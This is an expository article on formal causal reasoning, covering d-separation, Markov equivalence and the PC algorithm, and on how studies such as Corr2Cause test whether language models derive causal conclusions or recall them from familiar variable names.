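# Formal causal reasoning in large language models, and its dependence on meaningful variable names

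## What is formal causal reasoning?

Formal causal reasoning means drawing conclusions about cause and effect from stated premises, using rules that hold whatever the variables stand for. It is part of causal inference, a field that spans statistics, computer science and philosophy. The computer scientist Judea Pearl shaped much of the field's present form. In recent years, researchers have used formal causal reasoning to test large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

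A person or a program can say that smoking causes cancer without working anything out, because many books and articles repeat the result. Remembered facts of this kind are commonsense causal knowledge. Formal causal reasoning instead derives the answer from a rule. For example, if we know only that two variables, A and B, correlate, we can't look up whether A causes B. But we can reason that they may correlate because A causes B, because B causes A, or because something else causes both, so it does not follow that A causes B. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) draws the same distinction between empirical knowledge, such as the fact that a hot stove burns, and what it calls "pure causal reasoning", with the case of A and B as its example.

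When a question uses familiar words, such as "smoking" and "cancer", it is hard to tell from outside whether a language model derived its correct answer from the premises or ignored them and recalled a fact. If letters replace the words, recall no longer helps the model, and only deriving the answer from the premises does. To judge whether a model has derived the answer correctly, one has to know the correct derivation.

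### Causal graphs

The premises usually come as a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to direct effects and never form a loop. The technical name is directed acyclic graph, or DAG. If an arrow runs from A to B, then A is a parent of B and B is a child of A. If you can get from A to B by following arrows forwards, directly or through other variables, then A is an ancestor of B and B is a descendant of A.

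Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Models* (2018), a direct cause may stop being direct once the graph includes another variable that carries its influence. Missing arrows matter at least as much as those drawn, because the absence of an arrow from A to B is a definite assumption that A has no direct influence on B, while an arrow leaves the strength and shape of the influence open.

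A path between two variables is any unbroken route along the arrows, forwards or backwards, that visits no variable twice. A variable in the middle of a path can sit there in one of three ways:

- In a chain, A → B → C, the middle variable passes the influence on.
- In a fork, A ← B → C, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two, also called a confounder.
- In A → B ← C, two arrows point into the middle variable, which is then a collider, a common effect.

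Pearl's textbook chapter *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* has an example with a fork, a chain and a collider. The season influences whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler each make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The season is the middle of a fork between rain and the sprinkler. Wetness is a collider on the path from rain to the sprinkler but the middle of a chain on the path from rain to slipperiness, so whether a variable is a collider depends on the path.

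In chains and forks, two variables that go together become independent once we know the value of the middle variable. Rain and slipperiness are linked in a chain through wet pavement. Once we know that the pavement is wet, hearing that it rained tells us nothing more about how slippery it is. Rain and sprinkler form a fork because both depend on the season, and within any one season they are unrelated (if people set their sprinklers by the season and not by the weather). In a collider, two unrelated causes become dependent once we learn about their common effect. Pearl gives the example of a graduate school that admits students for either high grades or unusual musical talent. Even if grades and talent are unrelated in the population, they will correlate negatively among the school's students, because a student with poor grades must have been admitted for musical talent. Statisticians call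 this Berkson's paradox, and artificial intelligence researchers call it explaining away.

### d-separation

The rule that turns these observations into a procedure is d-separation, where the "d" stands for "directional". Take a causal graph, two variables X and Y, and a set Z of other variables with known values. Z may be empty. Then Z blocks a path between X and Y if at least one of the following is true:

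1. The path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z.
2. The path contains a collider such that neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z.

Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. If any path stays open, X and Y are d-connected given Z.

Bagheri, Alinejad and colleagues (2024) omit the clause about descendants when they state the rule in *C²P*, a method that leads language models through causal problems step by step. In their version, a collider blocks the path whenever the collider itself is not in Z. The omission makes no difference in many graphs, but it does in the following one.

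Suppose the graph has five variables and four arrows: A → C ← B, C → D and B → E. Whether A and E are independent depends on the only path between them, A → C ← B → E. On this path, C is a collider and B is the middle of a fork. D is not on the path, but it is a descendant of C.

Suppose first that Z is empty. C is a collider and neither C nor D is in Z, so C blocks the path, and A and E are independent.

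If we next add C to Z, the collider no longer blocks the path. B is the middle of a fork, so it would block the path only if it were in Z, which it is not. The path is therefore open, and A and E become dependent.

Putting D into Z instead of C has the same effect, by the clause about descendants, because learning the value of D gives indirect information about C. Anyone who used the shortened rule would see that C is not in Z, conclude that the path is blocked and wrongly answer "independent".

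Finally, if Z contains B as well as C, D, or both, the collider is still open, but the fork at B blocks the path. One block is enough, so A and E are independent again.

For example, let A and B be fair coins, with 1 for heads. C is 1 if at least one coin shows heads. D is a report of C and E is a report of B, each wrong one time in ten. The table shows how the probability that A shows heads depends on E.

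| Known values | Path from A to E | P(A=1) if E=1 | P(A=1) if E=0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | blocked at C | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C=1 | open | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| D=1 | open | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| C=1, B=1 | blocked at B | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D=1, B=0 | blocked at B | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If C is 1, at least one coin shows heads, so a report that B shows tails makes it very likely that A shows heads. Once we see coin B ourselves, the report adds no information. The probability in the bottom row is 0.90 instead of 0.50, but it does not depend on E, which is all that independence requires.

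This reasoning is formal because none of its steps used the fact that A and B were coins. If we renamed A "exercise" and E "umbrella sales" but kept the arrows, the same derivation would still be valid, however odd the result might sound.

### From the graph to the data

d-separation is a property of arrows, and independence is a property of probabilities. Two assumptions connect them.

The Markov condition is that every variable is independent of its non-descendants, given its parents. In the five-variable graph, for instance, D is independent of A, B and E once we know C. An equivalent way to put the condition is that the joint probability of all the variables splits into one factor for each variable given its parents:

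P(A, B, C, D, E) = P(A) · P(B) · P(C | A, B) · P(D | C) · P(E | B)

A third equivalent form, which matters most for tests of reasoning, is that if Z d-separates X from Y in the graph, then X and Y are independent given Z.

The condition can fail, most often because the graph omits a common cause, so that two variables correlate with no path to explain it. *Causal Models* also mentions common causes measured too coarsely. If a quantity influences two others and we record only whether it is high or low, the recorded value will not explain all of the correlation between them. Test questions usually exclude these problems by assumption. For example, the questions from Jin and colleagues begin by supposing a closed system of variables with nothing hidden.

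Faithfulness is the converse assumption that the Markov condition requires every independence in the probabilities, so none is a coincidence. It too can fail. Suppose X affects Z both directly and through Y, and a one-unit increase in X raises Z by two units directly but lowers it by two units through Y. The two effects cancel, so X and Z are uncorrelated even though X causes Z by both routes. Such exact cancellation is rare. In linear models, the parameter values that produce it provably have measure zero, so a random draw would practically never select them. *Causal Models* nonetheless treats faithfulness as a methodological principle rather than a truth about causation, which seems right because exact cancellation is still possible.

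Strictly speaking, the worked example also needed this assumption. An open path between A and E guarantees that they are dependent in at least one distribution that fits the graph, and in practice in almost all of them, but not in every one. The two-coin example doesn't need the assumption, because the table shows directly whether the coins are dependent.

### Markov equivalence

So far the graph was given and the independences followed from it. Scientists more often have the reverse problem of finding the graph from data that shows which variables are independent. Usually several graphs fit the same independences.

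Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent if they have the same d-separation relations, and therefore imply the same independences. The graphs equivalent to a given one make up its Markov equivalence class, and observational data alone cannot tell them apart. Papers on language models sometimes define equivalence more loosely, as "inducing the same joint distribution", but a graph without numerical parameters is compatible with many distributions. *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) states that two graphs have the same d-separation relations if and only if they are compatible with the same set of distributions.

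The smallest interesting case has three variables, with B in the middle:

- A → B → C
- A ← B → C
- A ← B ← C
- A → B ← C

In both chains and in the fork, A and C are dependent but become independent given B. In the collider, A and C are independent but become dependent given B. The chains and the fork therefore form one equivalence class, and the collider, A → B ← C, forms its own.

Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, use the same example and show the equivalence by algebra. A full description of the chain A → B → C requires P(A), P(B | A) and P(C | B). The fork requires P(B), P(A | B) and P(C | B). Both P(A) · P(B | A) and P(B) · P(A | B) equal P(A, B), so one can calculate the fork's probabilities from the chain's, and the two fit the data equally well. The collider requires P(B | A, C), which the probabilities for the chain or the fork do not in general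 include.

Listing every independence would be tedious for larger graphs, and Verma and Pearl's theorem makes it unnecessary. By this theorem, two causal graphs are Markov equivalent if and only if they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures. The skeleton is the graph with its arrowheads removed. A v-structure is a collider whose two parents have no arrow between them. If the parents are joined, they are dependent whatever else we know, so the collider can't be detected from the independences. When three variables are all joined to one another, all the ways of pointing the arrows without creating a loop are equivalent.

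The theorem makes it easy to find the equivalence class of the five-variable graph. The graph's skeleton has the links A–C, B–C, C–D and B–E, and its one v-structure is A → C ← B. Reversing the arrow from C to D would create a new v-structure, A → C ← D, because A and D are not joined. Reversing the arrow between B and E creates no v-structure, so the class contains two graphs. A reasoner who knows every independence among the five variables, and who accepts the Markov condition and faithfulness, can conclude that A is a cause of D but cannot tell whether B causes E or E causes B.

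A causal claim follows from the independences only if it is true in every graph of the class. A natural mistake is to check only one graph that fits the data, which can give the wrong answer when the class has more than one member. The best-known procedure for finding the whole class is the PC algorithm.

### Three levels of causal question

Some causal questions require more knowledge to answer than others. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts them into association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactuals (imagining).

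Questions of association are about how observing one thing changes the probability of another. In Pearl's example, a shopper who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. We write this as the conditional probability P(y | x) and can estimate it from the data alone.

Questions of intervention are about what happens if somebody acts. Pearl introduced the notation do(X=x) for them, which means setting X to the value x from outside and so cutting every arrow into X. This differs from observing X. If we see that the sprinkler is on, we can infer that the season is dry and that it probably has not rained, but we can infer neither if we turn it on ourselves. The intervention do(sprinkler = on) deletes only the arrow from season to sprinkler in the graph, and only the factor for the sprinkler given the season in the product of probabilities. With the right graph, one can often calculate the effect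 of an intervention from observational data, for example by averaging over a confounder, which is known as adjustment.

Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened in the same case had something been different. For example, if an untreated patient did not recover, would she have recovered with the drug? In symbols, this is P(y_x | x′, y′), the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′. Unlike a question about an intervention alone, a counterfactual question combines a fact from the actual world with an action in an imagined one. In addition to a graph, answering it generally requires equations that specify how each variable depends on its parents and on unobserved background factors, and a three-step procedure: abduction, action and prediction.

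Information from a lower level does not in general settle questions at a higher one. For example, the graphs A → B and A ← B are Markov equivalent, so no amount of data on the association between A and B can distinguish them. But an intervention on A can change B only in the first graph. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that, for almost all systems of causal mechanisms, data from one level leave questions at the higher levels undetermined.

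Pearl concluded from the hierarchy that machine learning systems which only fit patterns in data cannot reason about actions or explanations. This argument is weaker than it looks for language models, because the theorem limits what can be inferred from data. A test question that states the causal graph supplies the missing causal information, and the model only has to apply the rules to it. The hierarchy does not determine whether a language model can do this, so it has to be tested by experiment.

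### How researchers question and score the models

The result of such an experiment depends on how the researchers put the question. In direct answering, they score the model on an immediate yes or no, before it can write out any working. A chain of thought is working that the model writes down before its answer, often because the prompt asks for it. A reasoning model is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Even the small example above required finding a path, classifying each variable on it, looking for descendants and checking the known values. A model that fails under direct answering may have failed only because it could not write out these steps.

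Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. It can raise the model's score sharply, but the model may have learned only the surface features of the examples rather than the rule.

The last term concerns scoring. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, misleads when one answer is much commoner than the other. In Corr2Cause, the test that Jin and colleagues built, a model has to judge whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations, and it does follow in only 18.57% of the cases. A program that always answered "no" would be right 81% of the time without reading the questions. Many researchers therefore report F1, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct, recall is the share of the true "yes" cases that the model finds, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

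F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A program that always answers "no" finds none of the valid claims, so its F1 is zero. One that always answers "yes" has perfect recall and a precision of 18.57%, the share of claims that are valid, so its F1 is about 31%. An F1 of around 30% on this test is therefore no evidence of reasoning.

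## How can a test separate reasoning from remembered facts?

A correct answer about smoking and cancer earns the same score whether the model derived it or recalled it, and models do remember causal graphs, sometimes in detail. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a check in which researchers asked gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to list the arrows of "Asia", a widely used example network about lung disease. The list was almost perfect, missing only one auxiliary variable, and it included the arrow from smoking to lung cancer. The model showed little or no memory of four other networks. A test that used Asia with its original names would therefore reveal very little about this model's ability to reason.

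### The "causal parrots" argument

In *Causal Parrots* (2023), Zečević, Willig and colleagues argue that language models can only recite causal knowledge. They start from the hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues, which shows that observational data alone do not settle questions about interventions. Language models answer some causal questions correctly, although the theorem seems to rule this out however much they are trained, because they learn from text and have never intervened on anything.

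Zečević and colleagues explain this by a "loop hole". The theorem applies where no causal assumptions are available, but text is full of them. Someone can learn that temperature falls with altitude by measuring both in many places and running an algorithm on the data, or by reading the result on Wikipedia.

To make this precise, they use structural causal models, which combine a graph with equations and are also needed to answer counterfactual questions. A variable in such a model can stand for a causal fact about some other system. They call a model M₂ "meta" with respect to M₁ if observing M₂ is enough to answer questions about interventions in M₁. Their example is the correlation across countries between chocolate consumption (X) and Nobel laureates (Y), which they attribute to national wealth (Z). Let M₂ contain one variable, W, whose value is the graph X ← Z → Y. Anyone who observes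 W can see that no arrow runs from X to Y, so making a country eat more chocolate would not change its chance of having many laureates. In symbols, P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = P(Y=1), which is 1/4 with the numbers in the example. The observer needs no experiment to learn this, because W already contains the causal information. On this account, training text provides a language model with causal information in the same way.

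Zečević and colleagues then conjectured that whenever a model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the fact was in its training data and giving that fact in reply to the question minimised its training error. Proving this would require identifying the meta model behind the training text, showing that the causal facts are the best answers by the training objective, and showing that models give those answers. The researchers considered the first two steps practically infeasible and tested only the third, on GPT-3, Luminous, OPT and later GPT-4. They concluded that the models were rather weak parrots, which often failed to reproduce even facts one would expect their training data to contain.

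The argument is convincing as an account of how a model can know that smoking causes cancer. It is much less convincing as a limit on formal reasoning. The hierarchy theorem, as noted earlier, doesn't stand in the way when a question states its causal graph, and no remembered fact can answer a question about things that do not exist. Zečević and colleagues themselves tried short causal chains made of the invented words "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". GPT-4 answered all six of these correctly, and its two errors in fifteen questions came where real-world names appeared. One could save the conjecture by supposing that GPT-4 had memorised the pattern "if X causes Y and Y causes Z, then X causes Z". But a memorised pattern that works for any names is a rule. (Fifteen easy questions are of course thin evidence that a model can apply rules in general.)

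*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) also counts against the simplest form of the conjecture. It reports that models did no better on causal relations that occur in The Pile, a large public collection of training text, than on relations that do not. This evidence is only suggestive, because the models may not have remembered everything they had seen. Reliable memorisation can take a hundred or more repetitions.

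### The reply that recall is useful

Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, took the more favourable view that retrieving causal knowledge is useful in itself. Anyone who draws a causal graph begins with what people already know about the variables, and a model can supply much of that. Part of their evidence came from the Tübingen pairs, 108 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, where the task is to identify the cause. The models scored highly using only the variables' names, without any measurements. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) recount in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* that GPT models also beat earlier methods on a set of counterfactual questions, though each question typically had a single simple premise.

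Zečević and colleagues replied that high accuracy on the pairs does not amount to causal inference, or perhaps even to causal knowledge. The collection's compilers do not guarantee that every listed answer is right, and some pairs are obscure, such as the week of measurement and the protein content of cows' milk. Zečević and colleagues also point out that Kıcıman and colleagues accept correlations between causal facts as a reasonable explanation of the results. So the two groups largely agree about what the models were doing but disagree about its value.

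Whether recall is a problem depends on the use. Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, judged that models could answer from existing knowledge like "combined domain experts" but could not yet discover new knowledge satisfactorily. Researchers have since built tools that rely on this existing knowledge. *DMCD* (2026), for example, presents a method in which a model drafts a causal graph from the names and descriptions of the variables. *Can LLMs Leverage Observational Data?* (2025) warns that such drafts are only as good as the descriptions and the model's own knowledge. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) argues that feeding them into statistical algorithms undermines the algorithms' theoretical guarantees. Accurate recall is still useful to a scientist who wants a first draft, but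 a researcher measuring formal reasoning has to remove it or use questions where it leads to a wrong answer.

### Five ways to change the names

The usual method is to keep the question the same and change the variable names. The table gives an invented question with familiar names, followed by five renamed versions. The correct answer is "yes" in every row. Nothing affects both variables, so the difference between 30% and 10% must be an effect of the first variable on the second.

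| Names | Question |
|---|---|
| Familiar | Smoking affects cancer, and nothing affects both. Cancer occurs in 30% of cases with smoking and 10% without. Does smoking raise the chance of cancer? |
| Letters | A affects B, and nothing affects both. B occurs in 30% of cases with A and 10% without. Does A raise the chance of B? |
| Numbered placeholders | X1 affects X2, and nothing affects both. X2 occurs in 30% of cases with X1 and 10% without. Does X1 raise the chance of X2? |
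| Nonsense names | Ziklo affects gorvin, and nothing affects both. Gorvin occurs in 30% of cases with ziklo and 10% without. Does ziklo raise the chance of gorvin? |
| Against common sense | Sunscreen affects sunburn, and nothing affects both. Sunburn occurs in 30% of cases with sunscreen and 10% without. Does sunscreen raise the chance of sunburn? |
| Other letters | Q affects D, and nothing affects both. D occurs in 30% of cases with Q and 10% without. Does Q raise the chance of D? |

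Replacing names such as "smoking" and "cancer" with letters stops a model from using what it remembers about them. Alphabetical order is still a cue, because people tend to call the cause A and the effect B. Zečević and colleagues guarded against this in their letter chains ("A causes B, B causes C" and so on) by asking about stretches from the middle of a chain, shuffling the statements and using random letters, so that a model could not succeed by matching the first letter with the last.

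Replacing one set of letters with another, such as A and B with Q and D, tests for the same cue directly. Neither set is tied to remembered facts, so if a model's accuracy drops after the swap, the model must depend on particular letters or their order, which is a different weakness from relying on knowledge of the world.

Numbered placeholders are convenient because a program can generate as many as a graph needs. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) uses them, numbering the variables in order of first appearance. But the numbers again have an order, and X1, X2 and X3 look so alike that a long question becomes harder to follow for reasons unrelated to causation. The renaming also has to be complete. *DMCD* checks for memory by showing the model the variables of one dataset only as X1, X2 and so on, with all descriptions removed. In two other datasets, removing the descriptions would not have been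 enough, because a label such as "ram_global_prct" is self-explanatory and abbreviations such as "VPD" are standard in their field.

A sentence with nonsense names still looks like ordinary English, which helps separate the effect of losing meaning from the effect of seeing unusual algebraic symbols mid-sentence. An invented word may still have associations if it resembles a real one.

When variable names go against common sense, the model's knowledge conflicts with the premises. Recall favours "no" and derivation gives "yes", so this version is the best of the five at exposing recall. But a wrong answer can also come from sensible reasoning about the world that fails only to accept a premise. For example, people put on sunscreen on sunny days, when they are also more likely to burn. A reader who thinks of this will suspect a common cause and reject the conclusion, although the question rules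 a common cause out.

### The invariance argument and its limits

All these designs rely on one argument, which Yu and Zhou state formally. Let q be a question and T(q) the same question with new names. Let R be any reasoner that uses only the causal graph, the numbers and the query. Then

R(T(q)) = R(q) for every q.

Renaming the variables doesn't change the graph, the numbers or the query, so reasoning that uses only these gives the same answer. If a model's answer changes, and the change isn't due to chance, the model must have used something else.

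This is valid, but it assumes that T(q) is the same question, which is sometimes false in *Caliper*. One original question gives the probability of freckles for patients with and without a drug treatment, then asks whether taking the drugs increases the chance of freckles. After renaming, "freckles" is X3 in the premises, but the final question is about the chance of X2, which stands for "treatment". In another, the premises still mention people who "drink coffee", but the final question is about "X2 coffee". Even a perfect reasoner could not be expected to give the original answers to these questions. Yu and Zhou acknowledge some mildly ungrammatical phrases, but that understates the problem, since these questions are two of the three examples they print. Some of the name gap they measure must come from damaged text.

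They also apply the method to multiple-choice tests that have no causal graph, by replacing every noun with a placeholder. The argument does not apply to these tests. If a question is about the most plausible cause of an everyday event, the nouns carry most of the information needed to answer it, and there is no graph or set of numbers to reason from instead. Any reasoner should therefore be expected to do worse without the nouns.

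Choosing the variable names before writing the text is safer than replacing them afterward. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes how the CLadder benchmark starts with symbolic questions, computes their answers with a causal inference program and then puts the questions into English. Such a generator can produce the same question with any names. Yu and Zhou formally define renaming this way, but their procedure searches the finished text for words to replace.

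A model may do worse when only the variable names change, for example to X1 and X2, because it was relying on remembered facts or because familiar names make it easier to keep track of which variable is which. In the second case, a model that reasons imperfectly would make more mistakes with X1 and X2 even if it had recalled no facts in the original version, so the drop in accuracy alone is not enough to show recall.

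The absence of a gap doesn't prove that a model is reasoning either. The model could be using the shortcut "answer yes if the first percentage is larger than the second", which ignores names and so gives the correct answer to all six versions in the table. Now suppose that C affects both A and B, but A has no effect on B. B occurs in 35% of cases with C and 5% of cases without C, whether or not A is present. If C is present in five sixths of the cases with A and one sixth of the cases without A, B still occurs in 30% of cases with A and 10% without. The shortcut again gives "yes", which is now wrong whatever the names are. To detect the shortcut, a test has to keep the names and change the graph.

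A gap can also be zero because the model was guessing. When Yu and Zhou replaced the names in questions that already used nonsense names, the gap vanished, but the models were scoring near chance, so their accuracy could hardly fall. Averages can also hide changes. If new names turn ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the name gap is zero, although the model has violated invariance twenty times. It therefore helps to count changed answers as well as compare accuracies.

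### Content effects in people and models

People don't meet the standard of invariance either. Psychologists call it a content effect when the subject matter of a logical problem affects how well people solve it. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. In a 1983 experiment, Evans and colleagues found that people accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable.

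In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave the same new problems to people and to five language models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. Its 2022 preprint, *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, reports that 625 people took part at first, and another 360 later did one of the tasks with a bonus for a correct answer. In the main experiments, the models could not write out their reasoning before answering.

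The easiest task was to complete comparisons such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…". People and models did well whether or not the premise was true, and content had no significant effect on accuracy. For the syllogisms, the researchers wrote twelve groups of four arguments. Each group used the same three terms and covered every combination of valid or invalid argument and believable or unbelievable conclusion. People and all five models were significantly more accurate when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid arguments had unbelievable ones.

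The hardest task was the Wason selection task. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and they show D, F, 3 and 7. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The correct choice is D and 7, but many people choose D and 3. The task becomes easier when the rule is familiar, such as that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. In this study, people did no better than chance overall. The slowest 15% of them beat chance, but only with realistic rules. The larger models generally outperformed the people, and also did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones.

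The study also shows that nonsense names are not entirely neutral. Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla, tended to call nonsense syllogisms valid whether or not they were. In the Wason task, nonsense words changed the problem itself. The task normally requires recognising that a card fits the rule, for instance that "shoes" is a plural word, which is impossible with an invented word. The researchers therefore had to write rules of a different form, such as "if the cards have more bem, then they have less stope".

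Content effects persist in newer models, but they shrink when the model can write out its reasoning. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, built 1,280 syllogisms that cover all 64 types. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models they tested, on the held-out syllogisms.

| Argument | Conclusion | Direct answering | Chain of thought |
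|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | plausible | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid | implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid | implausible | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Invalid | plausible | 67.5% | 86.6% |

When the model answered directly, its accuracy fell by 39 points on valid arguments and 31 on invalid ones if plausibility conflicted with validity. The average of these two losses measures the content effect, which was 0.348 on a scale where 1 means that plausibility alone decides the answer. With a chain of thought, the effect fell to 0.096. In Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained to produce long reasoning, the effect fell from 0.213 to 0.014.

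Bertolazzi and colleagues also found one direction in the models' internal activity that corresponds to "valid" and another that corresponds to "plausible". The two were much more alike than either chance or the shared yes-or-no format would explain, and adding the "plausible" direction could change a model's judgement of validity. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) cites related work by Kim and colleagues, who found reasoning mechanisms that do not depend on content but are entangled with knowledge of the world. If that is right, a model that shows a content effect may still have learned the rule, but belief may interfere when the model applies it.

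Some competitions now combine accuracy and the content effect (CE) in one score. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a contest on syllogisms that used accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)). A system's score equaled its accuracy only if believability made no difference to its answers.

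## Can models infer causes from a list of correlations?

Jin and colleagues built Corr2Cause with letters as variables, so a model has nothing to recall about them. Each question lists which variables correlate and which are independent, then asks whether a causal claim follows. To answer, a model has to work out which causal graphs could have produced the independences.

### How Corr2Cause works

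Jin and colleagues started from graphs and wrote the text last. A program generated all 6,325 causal graphs with two to six variables, counting graphs that differ only in their lettering as one. It used d-separation to find the independences each graph implies and grouped the graphs into 2,376 Markov equivalence classes.

Every class yields a premise in plain English, which describes a hypothetical closed system of variables and lists all their statistical relations. For three variables, the premise might state that A correlates with C and B correlates with C, but A is independent of B. Premises about larger graphs also contain conditional statements, such as "B and D are independent given A and C." With six variables, the average premise is more than 400 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes).

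After the premise comes a hypothesis about two of the variables. There are six kinds:

- A directly causes B.
- B directly causes A.
- A causes B through something else.
- B causes A through something else.
- A and B have at least one common effect.
- A and B have at least one common cause.

The hypothesis counts as valid only if it is true in every graph of the equivalence class. In the three-variable example, the collider A → C ← B is the only graph that fits, so "A directly causes C" is valid.

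### The PC algorithm on a small case

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, finds the whole equivalence class without listing every graph. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) divides a Corr2Cause question into four stages: finding the skeleton, finding the v-structures, orienting the remaining links and checking the hypothesis. The algorithm covers the first three.

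Take four variables. A and B are independent. A and D are independent given C, and so are B and D. The other three pairs, A and C, B and C, and C and D, are dependent whatever else we know. (A complete list would add that A and D are also independent given B and C together, and likewise B and D given A and C, but this changes nothing.)

The algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, which gives six links. It then removes the link between any two variables that are independent, either outright or given other variables, and records the variables it conditioned on as the pair's separating set. Here it removes A–B, with an empty separating set, and A–D and B–D, each with C as the separating set. The remaining links, A–C, B–C and C–D, form the skeleton.

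Removing a link in this way assumes faithfulness. Corr2Cause questions do not state this assumption, although their answers depend on it. Without it, a graph with an arrow between every pair of variables could fit any list of independences, whichever way the arrows pointed, so a reasoner would have to answer "no" to every question.

The next stage is to find v-structures. A and B are both linked to C but not to each other. If C were the middle of a chain or a fork, A and B would be dependent until we knew C. But they are independent when we don't know C, so C must be a collider (A → C ← B). A and D become independent only once we know C, so C is not a collider between them, and the same holds for B and D.

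One link, C–D, still has no direction. If it ran from D to C, C would be a collider between A and D, which we have just excluded. So the arrow must be C → D. This inference is an instance of Meek's rules, which orient a link when only one direction is possible:

- If X → Y and Y–Z, and X and Z have no link, then Y → Z. Otherwise Y would be a new v-structure.
- If X → Y → Z and X–Z, then X → Z. Otherwise the arrows would form a loop.
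- Suppose P → R ← Q, P and Q have no link, and S has undirected links to P, Q and R. Then S → R. If R caused S, avoiding loops would require P → S and Q → S, and this would be a new v-structure.

The algorithm applies the rules until nothing changes. It outputs a completed partially directed acyclic graph, or CPDAG, which has an arrow wherever a link has the same direction in every graph in the class and a plain line wherever the direction varies. In this case every link has an arrow, so the class contains one graph, A → C ← B with C → D. The claims "C directly causes D" and "A causes D through something else" are valid, but "A and D have a common cause" is not.

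Without B in the premise, we know only that A and C are dependent, C and D are dependent, and A and D are independent given C. The skeleton is A–C–D. C is in the separating set, so there is no v-structure, and none of Meek's rules applies. Both chains and the fork through C fit the premise, so no edge can be oriented.

The hypothesis "C directly causes D" was valid and now is not, although the premise's statements about C and D are unchanged. B, a variable with no link to D, had determined the direction of the arrow between C and D. So a model can't succeed by using only the statements that mention the two variables in the hypothesis.

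### Why "no" is usually right

Four variables form six pairs, and each pair has six possible hypotheses, which makes 36 in total. Even in the example where the whole graph is known, only six are valid: three direct causes, two indirect causes and one common effect. If B is left out, none of the 18 hypotheses about the other three variables is valid.

The whole dataset has the same imbalance. The share of valid hypotheses rises from 3% with three variables to 19% with six. Small graphs are over-represented in the test questions, so only about 15% of the test hypotheses are valid. Always answering "no" is therefore right about 85% of the time, but its F1 is zero. Always answering "yes" gives an F1 of about 26%.

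In 2023, Jin and colleagues tested seventeen existing models, and none did much better than that. The best F1 score was 33.4%, from BART MNLI, a small older model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. GPT-4 scored 29.1%. GPT-3 Curie output "yes" every time and scored 26.4%.

The researchers compared these results with uniform random guessing, for which they report an F1 of 20.4% and an accuracy of 62.8%. Uniform guessing would be right half the time and have an expected F1 of about 23%, so the reported F1 is a little too low. GPT-4 was only slightly better than guessing by either figure.

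GPT-4's answers depended much more on the kind of hypothesis than on the correlations. It rejected every claim of direct causation, including the valid ones. But it accepted nearly nine in ten claims that two variables had a common cause or a common effect, most of them wrongly.

This was a test of direct answering, because the prompt asked for just "Yes" or "No". But room to reason did not rescue the models of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 two worked examples and told it to think step by step, its F1 rose only from 21.7% to 25.4%. (Fine-tuned models scored far higher, until the researchers changed the letters or the wording.)

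### Giving the model the procedure

A model with room to reason may still lack a procedure to follow. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) supplied one in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*. Their method, PC-SubQ, splits the PC algorithm into eight fixed questions. One covers the fully linked graph, one the skeleton, four the v-structures, one the remaining arrows and one the verdict on the hypothesis. Each prompt includes worked examples and only the earlier answers needed, without the reasoning behind them. A single Corr2Cause question takes sixteen calls to the model.

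PC-SubQ had a higher F1 than five other prompting methods on all five models tested, including GPT-4-turbo and Google's Gemini Ultra 1.0. The largest gain was for Google's PaLM 2, whose F1 rose from 30% with ordinary worked examples to 64% with PC-SubQ. One of the other methods simply told the model to apply the PC algorithm, so naming the algorithm was not enough to match PC-SubQ on these models.

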